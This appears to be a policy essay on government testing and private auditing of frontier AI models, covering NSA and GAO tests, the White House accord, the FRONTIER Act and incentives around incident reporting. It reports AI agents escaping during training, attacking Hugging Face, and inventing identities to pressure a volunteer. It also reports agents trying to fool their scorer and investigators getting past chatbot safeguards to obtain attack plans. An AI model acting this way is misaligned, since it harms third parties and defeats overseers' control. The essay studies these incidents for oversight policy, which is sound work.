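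There are several reasons to be careful with Warner's remark. He was repeating what someone else had told him, and the NSA has not said what it found. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that he was describing an internal exercise in which the agency reportedly used Mythos to probe its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who made the remark famous by quoting it in The Economist, later wrote that it would be a mistake to read it literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and regretted not having added caveats. According to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos found vulnerabilities within hours. That is a weaker claim, because an attacker who finds a flaw may still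 have to get past other defenses to break in.

The remark is also hard to trace to an official record. Straight Arrow and TechRadar both say it was made at a hearing but don't identify which one. Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* attributes it to a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing and cites The Economist, but the passage it reproduces gives only the date. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* has a longer version but cites no transcript. The safest conclusion is that the NSA ran a test whose results alarmed its director. Outsiders cannot tell how many systems Mythos got into, or whether they were live networks or copies.

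The episode supports both sides of the argument over the NSA's role. Probably only the NSA could have run that test, but the public learned the result only from a senator's striking sentence, which neither researchers nor Anthropic's competitors could check.

### Objections to the NSA's role

Secrecy is the most common complaint. On August 3 five Democratic senators, including Warner, asked the administration to explain how it would classify models as risks, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions could push customers toward Chinese models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Secrecy is reasonable for the tests themselves. If the NSA published them, developers could train models to do well or badly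 on them, and attackers would learn which skills the government worries about. These reasons don't explain why the framework's confidentiality rules or the criteria for trusted partners should be secret, and the order did not classify the framework. The senators asked for a public answer with a classified annex if necessary, which seems workable.

The NSA also has its own uses for these models. Kosiba said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. The New York Times reported that the agency was already using Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to assess how well it could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A separate June directive tells the security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. An agency in this position may be reluctant to report a finding that would lead a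 developer to weaken the model, or to disclose a software flaw it wants to exploit.

Defenders of the arrangement can answer that people who attack networks are the ones who can recognize a dangerous attacker, and that the order sets rules on how the government uses its access and on nondisclosure. But outsiders can't check those rules while the framework is unpublished. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centers have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money, and the agencies would still make the final decision. This would help catch technical errors but do less about the NSA's conflicting interests, because both centers already work under Defense Department contracts and the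 NSA is part of that department.

Delay matters to companies that release new models every few months. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has argued that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours and wants a flexible structure for exchanging information instead, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). But thirty days is a maximum, and the time has some value for defenders. Ball and Frazier (discussed below) point out that developers often know what their models can do weeks or months before hospitals, small businesses and local governments can prepare.

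Using a short window also requires enough skilled people. Rajeev Gupta of the insurer Cowbell doubted that any agency had the staff to evaluate models as fast as they are developed. He suggested an industry-funded body under government authority, like the one nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). Axios likewise reported doubts about how much cybersecurity talent the administration had left after several White House departures and the sidelining of CISA. Those doubts are a reason to keep CAISI's 40 evaluations, whatever the NSA adds. Even before Trump signed the order, the NSA was expected to handle classified testing, according to Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). A civilian center can do the rest more openly.

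### Whether the president could compel a test

All of this assumes that developers cooperate. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argue that the president probably could not compel them to. They consider three laws and quickly dismiss two, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would be unlikely to accept such strained readings of them.

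The third, the Defense Production Act of 1950, is a more serious candidate. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to require AI model testing, though Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Congress passed the act to help the government get the goods it needs in an emergency. It lets the president make companies accept and prioritize defense contracts, and it offers loans and grants for producing critical materials. It also lets the government collect information from companies, including by inspecting their "books, records and properties". Ball and Frazier read that last power as a way to find weak points in the supply chains the country would need in a war, and conclude that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly under any part of the act.

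A power to inspect books and records sounds closer to a controls audit than to a model test. But the objection about purpose would apply to that power too, since an AI company's containment failures are not obviously a question of industrial supply.

Ball and Frazier published their article on May 5, before the order and the Fable directive, and did not consider export-control law. The directive showed that the government can stop a company from distributing a model, at least until a challenge is decided. Straight Arrow called it the first use of export controls on an AI model rather than hardware, and described its legal basis as contested. Commerce could withhold Fable from foreigners, but that power did not entitle it to examine Anthropic's unreleased models or security logs. The threat of another directive may still persuade companies to volunteer, which would make the scheme less voluntary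 than the order suggests.

Ball and Frazier think self-interest would be enough to get companies to take part voluntarily. No company wants to be blamed for cyberattacks after skipping a federal test, and in their view a voluntary scheme is the best way to avoid a compulsory one. They propose that CAISI test models two or three weeks before release and share worrying results with CISA, which could use an existing emergency fund to help likely victims prepare. They say CISA would have to handle the information as carefully as it does reports from security researchers, so that companies don't conclude that cooperating leads to leaks. Congress could also supply the missing authority, as Warner and others want.

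### Models and incidents that the tests miss

If testing covers only state-of-the-art models, the threshold rises as the leading models improve. A model that would have qualified in June 2026 may no longer qualify a year later, even though it will be just as good at hacking, cheaper, and available to more people. Solender and Curi also reported that many companies with less advanced systems are likely to be left out.

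The framework does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, however capable they are. This is a large exception because once someone has a copy, the developer can neither withdraw it nor stop the user from removing its safeguards. Testing before release is therefore more useful for these models than for any others. The administration leaves them out because it wants American open models to become the world's first choice, and Nextgov notes that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are releasing increasingly capable and cheaper ones. An American test would not stop a Chinese release, but CAISI has shown with DeepSeek that the government can at least evaluate such models after release, without anyone's agreement, and warn people about what they can do.

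An attacker may not need the best model. The unskilled attacker in GAO's February example succeeded with commercial AI services. Anthropic withheld its first Mythos model in April, and developers have regularly introduced models with similar abilities since then. Carefully testing the first model to reach a given level gives defenders some warning, but it does not keep those abilities scarce for long.

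Testing before release can also come too late. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype in an internal test. Officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which would mean the government saw a model only after the stage when these events happened. CAISI's agreements can allow earlier testing, since it has evaluated models that remain unreleased. But even an early capability test would mostly have confirmed that OpenAI's models were good at exploiting software, which OpenAI was already measuring when the models got out. It would not have shown that staff had seen an alert on June 27 and let the run continue.

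Government testing can itself cause incidents. On August 4 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. A state laboratory that tests the most capable models with reduced safeguards therefore needs to contain them at least as well as it would require a company to, and to be as willing to report containment failures.

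### GAO's tests without permission

The government can also test models without asking permission. For *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report by GAO, the congressional watchdog, investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring. They tested whether the products would help someone plan a physical attack, so the results don't measure hacking skill. GAO randomly assigned each product to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four eventually produced feasible plans, each in under 12 hours. The safeguards reacted every time, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but investigators got around them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but the products assembled it in hours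 instead of weeks or months.

Investigators ran a simple experiment only once with each product, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). One success proves that the safeguards can fail, but not how often they do or which company's are best. GAO did not disclose which product gave which result. All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

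Posing as a customer is useful for a government that cannot compel access. The developer cannot decline the test, prepare a special version for it or choose when it happens. Investigators see the model with the safeguards a customer would encounter, whereas CAISI often tests models with weakened safeguards. GAO also published its main findings while withholding details that could help an attacker, which suggests that the NSA could release more than it has. The same approach would work for testing hacking skill in any model on sale, but it would not cover models that a company uses only internally or give testers access to the logs from a training run.

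## Audits by outside firms: the White House accord and the bills in Congress

Inspectors have to go into a developer's company to find out how it supervises the agents running there. Most American proposals would assign these inspections to private firms, and in September 2026 six companies promised to hire such firms.

### What six companies signed

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The accord, which is about a page long, asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

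The company first needs controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. The controls should also keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on what they find.

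The arrangement fits what went wrong at OpenAI fairly well, because an auditor and a board committee could each have noticed the warnings that never reached the company's leaders. The outside check is a controls audit, and it is a national-security audit only if a government also asks for it.

The accord leaves most of the difficult choices to the companies. Accounts of it mention no rule on who picks or pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, when the first audit is due or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. A company could hire a firm for a week, show it only written policies and still claim to have kept its word. There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

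The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they may fill some of these gaps. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as deliberately light-touch, with a vague reference to future laws. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

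It is unclear whether anyone has yet carried out an audit under the accord. The nearest thing is probably a separate commitment by Anthropic. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

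An evaluator present every day could see an alert like OpenAI's of June 27 while staff were still deciding how to respond, whereas a yearly auditor might read about it months later, if at all. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to a government and are backed by legal powers, while Anthropic can ask its evaluators to leave.

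### METR's review of Anthropic

On November 5 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report understated the acceleration.

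METR, an outside reviewer, was able to correct Anthropic's account of itself only because Anthropic had opened its records. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. That reason may well be genuine, since describing a faster way to do research lets others copy it. Even so, readers can't judge whether the evidence supports METR's estimate.

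The review measured the pace of progress and did not audit companies' controls, so a company's score would not show how good its containment was.

Anthropic's concern about competitors is a reason to withhold evidence from the public, but not from the Commerce Department, which doesn't train rival models. A law could therefore require a full report to the government and a redacted one for everyone else. The main bill in Congress takes roughly this approach.

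### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It covers models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its requirements increase with how much a company earns and spends.

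A large developer, meaning one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed that framework. The auditor would have access to the staff, records and systems it needed, and would assess the company's internal controls in detail. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

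Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private firm licensed by the Commerce Department. This verifier would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough and whether the company was following them. It would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the company. The company would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on whether the fixes were adequate.

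Brundage and colleagues worried that audit findings become outdated within days or weeks. The bill addresses this by requiring the verifier to file a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding no longer holds. Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident.

The standard verifiers would apply is harder to define precisely. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A company that expects its model to help cure major diseases could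 use that test to justify considerable risk, and a verifier would have no agreed method for showing that the company was wrong.

Companies would not need permission to release a model, but a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The power over development and internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

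The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the limits on this power. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The company can request a fast hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Had this been law in June, Anthropic could at least have demanded reasons, an end date and a hearing if the government had shut down Fable on those grounds. Officials might have avoided these requirements by citing another ground for export controls.

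Developers would also have to report what the bill calls critical safety incidents. These are theft of a model's weights or tampering with them, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers would have 72 hours to report once they have enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

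The bill does not define loss of control, which could affect what companies have to report. In OpenAI's case, the attack on Hugging Face would probably count, but it's harder to say whether the agents' takeover of the company's package service in June would. If it did, the 72-hour reporting period would have started by July 5, when responders discovered how much control the agents had, and ended by July 8. The government would then have had a warning three days before the Hugging Face break-in began on July 11, though officials would still have had to recognize its importance.

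Incident reports would go in confidence to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. But state attorneys general could opt in to receive them too, and those who did could also sue companies that broke the reporting rules, for up to $1 million per violation per day. The section on reporting contains no safe harbor. The bill exempts verifiers' reports, but not incident reports, from the federal freedom-of-information law, although that law's general protection for trade secrets might cover parts of an incident report.

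There are also doubts about the office that would carry out the bill. The bill creates the position of Under Secretary in a line of its definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this. The sponsors' summary describes no staff or budget for the office, yet the Under Secretary would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days.

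### Other proposals for compulsory review

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to the administration in May, as Godoy (2026) reported in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. OpenAI published its own plan in early June, before its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, goes through OpenAI's plan provision by provision. Third Way, another think tank, published *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) in August. Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the bill's terms.

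| Proposal | Who examines the company or model | What triggers it | Can the government stop a release? | What someone must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | A general promise, with no date | No | Nothing specified |
| FRONTIER Act | An outside auditor, plus a licensed verifier at the largest companies | A yearly audit; a verifier's report at least every six months or when Commerce asks | Yes, temporarily, if the Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Theft of weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, dangerous deception of the developer |
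| OpenAI's blueprint | An outside auditor, CAISI, and assessors with CAISI certification | A yearly audit, periodic assessments and a CAISI test before release | No | Critical safety incidents involving deployed models |
| ARI | CAISI | A planned release | Not directly, but failure costs the company government contracts | Nothing specified |
| Third Way | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | A planned release, with further checks before and after | Yes, if the model fails its review | Nothing specified |
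| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that register with Commerce and certify themselves | A general duty on developers | Only if a court agrees that there is a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Evaluators must report an imminent risk |

OpenAI would make a CAISI test compulsory for the most capable models once the center had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission. That seems right, given CAISI's small budget.

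The blueprint's assessors would also examine internal deployments and how companies monitor their own systems, which would have been useful at OpenAI. The blueprint's duty to report incidents is narrower because it applies only to deployed models. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was not deployed, so on a plain reading, OpenAI's proposal would not have required the company to report the prototype's part in the attack.

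ARI proposes screening new models for skill at cyberattacks and weapons development, and withholding government contracts from those that fail. Withholding contracts is attractive because the government already decides what it buys, but it would put little pressure on a company that sells mostly to private customers. ARI also wants Congress to set up a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department.

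Third Way's proposal goes furthest in regulating releases. Sexton argues that someone should be required to decide whether each new frontier model is safe before its public release, and he criticizes the FRONTIER Act for not requiring this decision. He doesn't think this would give the government a new veto, because the Fable directive showed that it already has one and uses it unpredictably. Reviews would continue throughout development, so they could reveal a failure in training, but refusing to approve a release wouldn't help if a model had already escaped from a test.

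Anthropic's draft would make blocking a model much harder. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

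The Fable directive probably explains much of this. A finding that a jailbroken model could write proofs of concept would hardly have persuaded a court that more than 50 people were in imminent danger. Anthropic had good reason to want protection against another sudden shutdown, but it would also cover a less careful developer with a more dangerous model. Hashim does credit the draft with better company security provisions than the FRONTIER Act's, and with ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research.

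It was also a retreat from what Anthropic had asked for in June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency was no longer enough and that governments had to play a larger role. Khan describes the framework the company published then as letting the government block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. After the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's section on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address other complaints. In November, Amodei called for legislation that included testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. It's hard to know which of these positions the company's lobbyists would defend if a bill came to a vote.

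### Objections to private auditors

Small companies worry about cost, and Khan compares compulsory audits to a toll that a startup must pay just as it reaches the frontier. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that they have tied its duties to spending. Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte argue that this leaves smaller developers free to build. The likely costs seem to support their argument. A verifier that used fifty times METR's $400,000 worth of model time every six months would use $120 million worth over three years, a little over 1 percent of the minimum spending that puts a company in the bill's top category. Salaries would add to this, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

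ARI's proposal would set lower thresholds, covering companies that spend $100 million a year on computing power for training frontier models or earn $500 million a year from AI products. This would impose costs on more companies but may stay effective for longer. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, so a company that learned to train a dangerous model cheaply could stay outside the audits until Congress changed the law.

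Companies also fear that audits will expose their secrets. An auditor who can see everything is one more person for a foreign intelligence service to recruit or hack. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could make its yearly auditor work on the premises and could restrict copying and note-taking. It could impose only narrowly tailored restrictions on a verifier, whose report would have to describe any serious limit on its access. These rules are a sensible compromise, though a ban on copying could easily ruin an inquiry like METR's at OpenAI, which depended on a copy of the agents' messages. The bill is less clear about what happens to the reports. One clause gives participating state attorneys general a redacted copy of the verifier's report, while another lets them opt in to receive the reports themselves.

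The shortage of qualified auditors is a bigger problem. Khan doubts that a meaningful pool of them exists, and most people with the right experience work at the companies that need auditing. OpenAI proposes that CAISI certify assessors and give grants to new ones. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract to specialists, and companies would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after Commerce licenses the first one with room for a client. Applicants for a license would also have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. Depending on how Commerce wrote the rule, even METR might have trouble meeting this requirement, because it accepts free access to models from companies it reviews.

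A delay before auditors are available would matter more if federal law displaced state rules in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and OpenAI and Anthropic also want federal law to override state rules on frontier safety. Khan warned that under OpenAI's plan the state rules could disappear before the federal ones worked. Brad Carson, ARI's president, objected more broadly to the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, telling Roll Call (2026) that it would turn the current floor for state legislation into a ceiling.

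Even a well-staffed yearly audit can become a formality if the auditor only checks whether a company followed its own framework, because a company that wrote an easy one will pass. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the FRONTIER Act because its verifiers would judge whether the framework is adequate, and because it doesn't write technical standards into law that would soon be out of date. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks. These provisions address the problem well for the largest companies, but companies below the top category would have no verifier, so much would depend on how demanding the minimum requirements are. Anthropic's draft offers less protection, because it would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

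An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it, because a strict auditor may lose the contract. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that, under Anthropic's draft, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft forbids payment that depends on the result, as the FRONTIER Act does for yearly audits, but a company could still hire a more lenient auditor next time.

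Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, answers that the FRONTIER Act lets the government revoke a verifier's license if its work proves inadequate. The Commerce Department could also order a new assessment to check an earlier one. Both powers would give verifiers a reason not to be lenient. The threat of a lawsuit would add little deterrence, because the bill makes verifiers immune unless they cause death or serious injury through willful misconduct.

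Khan's suggestions of rotating auditors and having someone else select them address the problem more directly. She also asks why private firms should do the audits at all, since there are few enough frontier developers, about five, for government staff to examine. A government examiner would not need the company's business. Sexton, however, worries that an administration could use control over releases to punish companies it dislikes, and the treatment of Fable makes that fear reasonable. Letting Commerce assign a private verifier to each company and charge the company for it could provide most of the benefit of both approaches. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to pay a registration fee, so Congress would only need to extend that fee.

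## How compulsory reporting could lead companies to find and tell less

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents without offering them a safe harbor, so a company's lawyers might conclude that it faces less legal risk if nobody there notices an incident. If companies responded by looking less hard for incidents, both they and the government would know less than they did before the law.

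### Four ways a reporting duty could backfire

A useful incident report explains what failed, when staff noticed and what they did next. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that this information could be just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. For example, engineers elsewhere can learn from OpenAI's account of its June 27 alert to take messages between agents seriously, but California could also use it to argue that the attack was foreseeable. A report can also hurt the company in later cases, because a company that has told the government its agents can get past a certain control can hardly claim to be surprised when they do so again.

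A company can avoid filing incident reports by looking for fewer incidents. It could read a smaller sample of its agents' transcripts, delete logs sooner or set its monitors to raise fewer alarms. Each of these would also save money, so a regulator would struggle to tell whether the company was avoiding reports or just cutting costs. This is probably the most harmful way a company might respond to a reporting duty, because the company can't fix problems it hasn't found. A company that had to report everything it found might skip a search like the one in which Anthropic found break-ins by its own models.

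Companies that do find incidents may report as little as the law allows. A cautious lawyer would read a vague term such as the FRONTIER Act's "loss of control" narrowly, and would tell staff not to write down conclusions until they were certain, so that the deadline started later. A company can sometimes avoid reporting an incident by calling it something else. According to a note from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, many companies already gather user complaints, bug reports and records of model flaws without calling any of them harms or incidents. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if a deadline leaves no time to find the cause, companies will file premature and unreliable reports.

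Finally, companies with a legal duty to report might stop giving the fuller accounts they now give voluntarily. OpenAI's August report covered months of events in more detail than a government form would probably require. Under a reporting duty, a company could file the form, tell journalists that it had met its obligations and say nothing more. The Forum is also worried about private exchanges between developers. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which recipients may use only for safety and security. According to the Forum, the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, though its brief doesn't describe any. If telling a competitor's engineers about a near miss could trigger a reporting duty, companies would, in the Forum's words, "rationally limit what they share".

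### Who has made the argument about AI

Few people have made the full argument about AI. Hoefer explains most clearly how reports can become evidence, but he welcomes incident reporting and treats the legal exposure as a problem to solve. The Forum, whose members would have to file many of the reports, asks for precise definitions but doesn't oppose reporting duties in themselves. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and Brass expected developers to be reluctant to disclose anything that increased their legal exposure, and proposed safe harbors from liability. An opinion article in Independent Australia predicts more bluntly that organizations "will hide near misses if disclosure brings only punishment".

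Supporters are hardest to find for the claim that AI companies would look for fewer incidents under compulsory reporting. The AI Incident Database's note comes closest, suggesting that product liability for software may make it harder for companies to collect incidents at all. But that concerns liability for harm, which a company could face with or without a duty to report. AI companies don't seem to have made this argument publicly either, and OpenAI's own policy blueprint included a duty to report some incidents.

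This silence is weak evidence against the argument, since no company would want to announce that it planned to respond to a safety law by looking less hard for problems. But without such statements, most of the support for the argument has to come from economic theory and the experience of other industries, such as aviation.

### What the economic models show

Economists studied the underlying problem long before frontier AI existed, mostly as it applies to sellers, polluters and dishonest employees. Their results give the argument some support, though perhaps less than its defenders hope.

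Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, models buyers and sellers who can investigate what something is worth before they trade it. In the model, people who may keep their findings secret investigate too much from society's point of view. Some information increases the value of the thing, but some is only foreknowledge, which may help one side get a better price without making anyone else better off. Shavell concludes that sellers should have to disclose what they know, and that only buyers may need the freedom to stay silent. For example, a buyer who suspects there is oil under a farm may not pay for a survey if he has to show the farmer the results before they agree on a price.

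An AI developer looks more like a seller, so the paper supports compulsory disclosure more than it supports silence. But the result for sellers depends on both sides starting out equally well informed, and a developer knows much more about its models than its customers do, even before it searches any logs. When sellers start out better informed, voluntary disclosure can sometimes be more efficient.

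Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, offer more support for letting companies stay silent. In their model, each firm makes a different product and can pay to find out how much harm its product is likely to cause. Customers know only the range of possible harms. If the law allows silence, firms announce good results and keep bad ones to themselves. Customers become suspicious of silent firms, but they can't distinguish those with bad results from those that haven't investigated and don't know their product's risk.

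Disclosure rules affect how much a firm gains from investigating the harm its product causes. Let h be that harm and π(h) the firm's profit when customers know h. If the firm must disclose, the value of learning h is the average of π(h) over the possible values of h, minus the profit the firm would earn if customers assumed average harm. If the firm may stay silent, customers assume that a silent firm's product causes harm H, which is higher than average. The firm then reveals h only if it is below H, and gains π(h) − π(H) by doing so. The value of learning h is the expected value of that gain, counted as zero when h is H or higher.

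Polinsky and Shavell prove that a firm gains more from learning how risky its product is when disclosure is voluntary. The firm can suppress a bad result, and it loses more by remaining ignorant because customers are suspicious of silence. More firms therefore investigate. Customers may be better or worse off as a result, and the model gives no simple rule for telling which. Any advantage of voluntary disclosure comes from the additional good news that reaches customers, who still don't hear the bad news.

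Incident reports are almost always bad news, so this advantage would mostly disappear for AI incidents. But the firms in the model can't use what they learn to make their products safer, while an AI developer can repair a faulty control without telling anyone. Polinsky and Shavell therefore leave out this benefit of a secret search. It is probably more important than the lost advantage, since repairing faults is the main reason to search the logs.

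The results also depend on who pays for harm. They hold under negligence rules, where a firm pays only if it was careless, but not if a firm must compensate customers for all harm. In that case customers don't need to know the risk, and compulsory and voluntary disclosure work equally well. This is less reassuring for AI, because the victim of an escaped agent may never have bought anything from its developer. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the state can discover, at least sometimes, whether a firm has the information it must disclose.

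*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) shows how liability can discourage a company from monitoring its own employees. Monitoring deters some misconduct, but it also makes the government more likely to learn about the rest. In the paper's example, five employees break the law if the company doesn't monitor them, and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each violation. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. If the company pays a fine F for each detected violation, it expects to pay F without monitoring and 1.5F with it, plus the cost of the monitoring. Raising the fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

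Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to make liability depend on whether the company monitored properly. If a company that doesn't monitor expects to pay twice the cost of monitoring in fines, it saves money by monitoring properly and avoiding the fines. They ultimately prefer a mixed system with high penalties that are substantially reduced for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Those companies would still pay enough to reflect the harm they cause.

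They assume that companies try to maximize profit and that courts can recognize good monitoring. They also assume that the wrongdoers are people, who behave better if they expect to be caught. It isn't clear that AI agents would, since OpenAI's agents responded to the scorer they expected by trying to fool it. If monitoring deters agents less than it deters people, liability could discourage monitoring even more than the example suggests. But monitoring can also stop an agent partway through a task or show engineers what to change in training, whether or not the agent fears being caught.

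*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who already know they have caused harm and must decide whether to admit it. They report if the penalty for reporting is no higher than the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty for being caught. Someone who faces a one-in-four chance of a penalty of 20 will report if the penalty for reporting is 5 or less. Setting it at 5 doesn't weaken deterrence, since the person expects to lose 5 either way. The government also no longer has to investigate people who report.

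Kaplow and Shavell think the discounts governments offer are often too small. They also argue that when the authorities know someone has broken the law but don't know who, the less evidence they have, the larger the discount should be. By that standard, OpenAI deserved much more credit for its October disclosure about disabled monitoring than for its July announcement.

This model assumes that people know what they have done, which is its weak point when applied to AI. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that this isn't always true, since a firm may not realize that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A developer that hasn't read its logs is in a similar position, and even complete immunity wouldn't get it to report an incident it doesn't know about.

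### A worked example

An invented example combines the decisions to search and to report. A company is deciding whether to search a month of its agents' logs, which would cost c. The search has a chance p of finding an incident, which would be worth b to fix and would cost L to report. If the company doesn't search, there is a chance q that an auditor will find an incident it missed, and it then loses F.

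The company expects to gain p(b − L) − c if it searches and to lose pqF if it doesn't, so searching is the better choice when p(b − L + qF) is greater than c. In this example, p is 0.2, b is 15 and c is 2, with all amounts of money in the same units.

| Rule | Cost of reporting (L) | Expected loss from audits (qF) | Value of searching, p(b − L + qF) | Does the company search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
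| The company may stay silent | 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| It must report | 8 | 0 | 1.4 | No |
| It must report, with a safe harbor | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | Yes |
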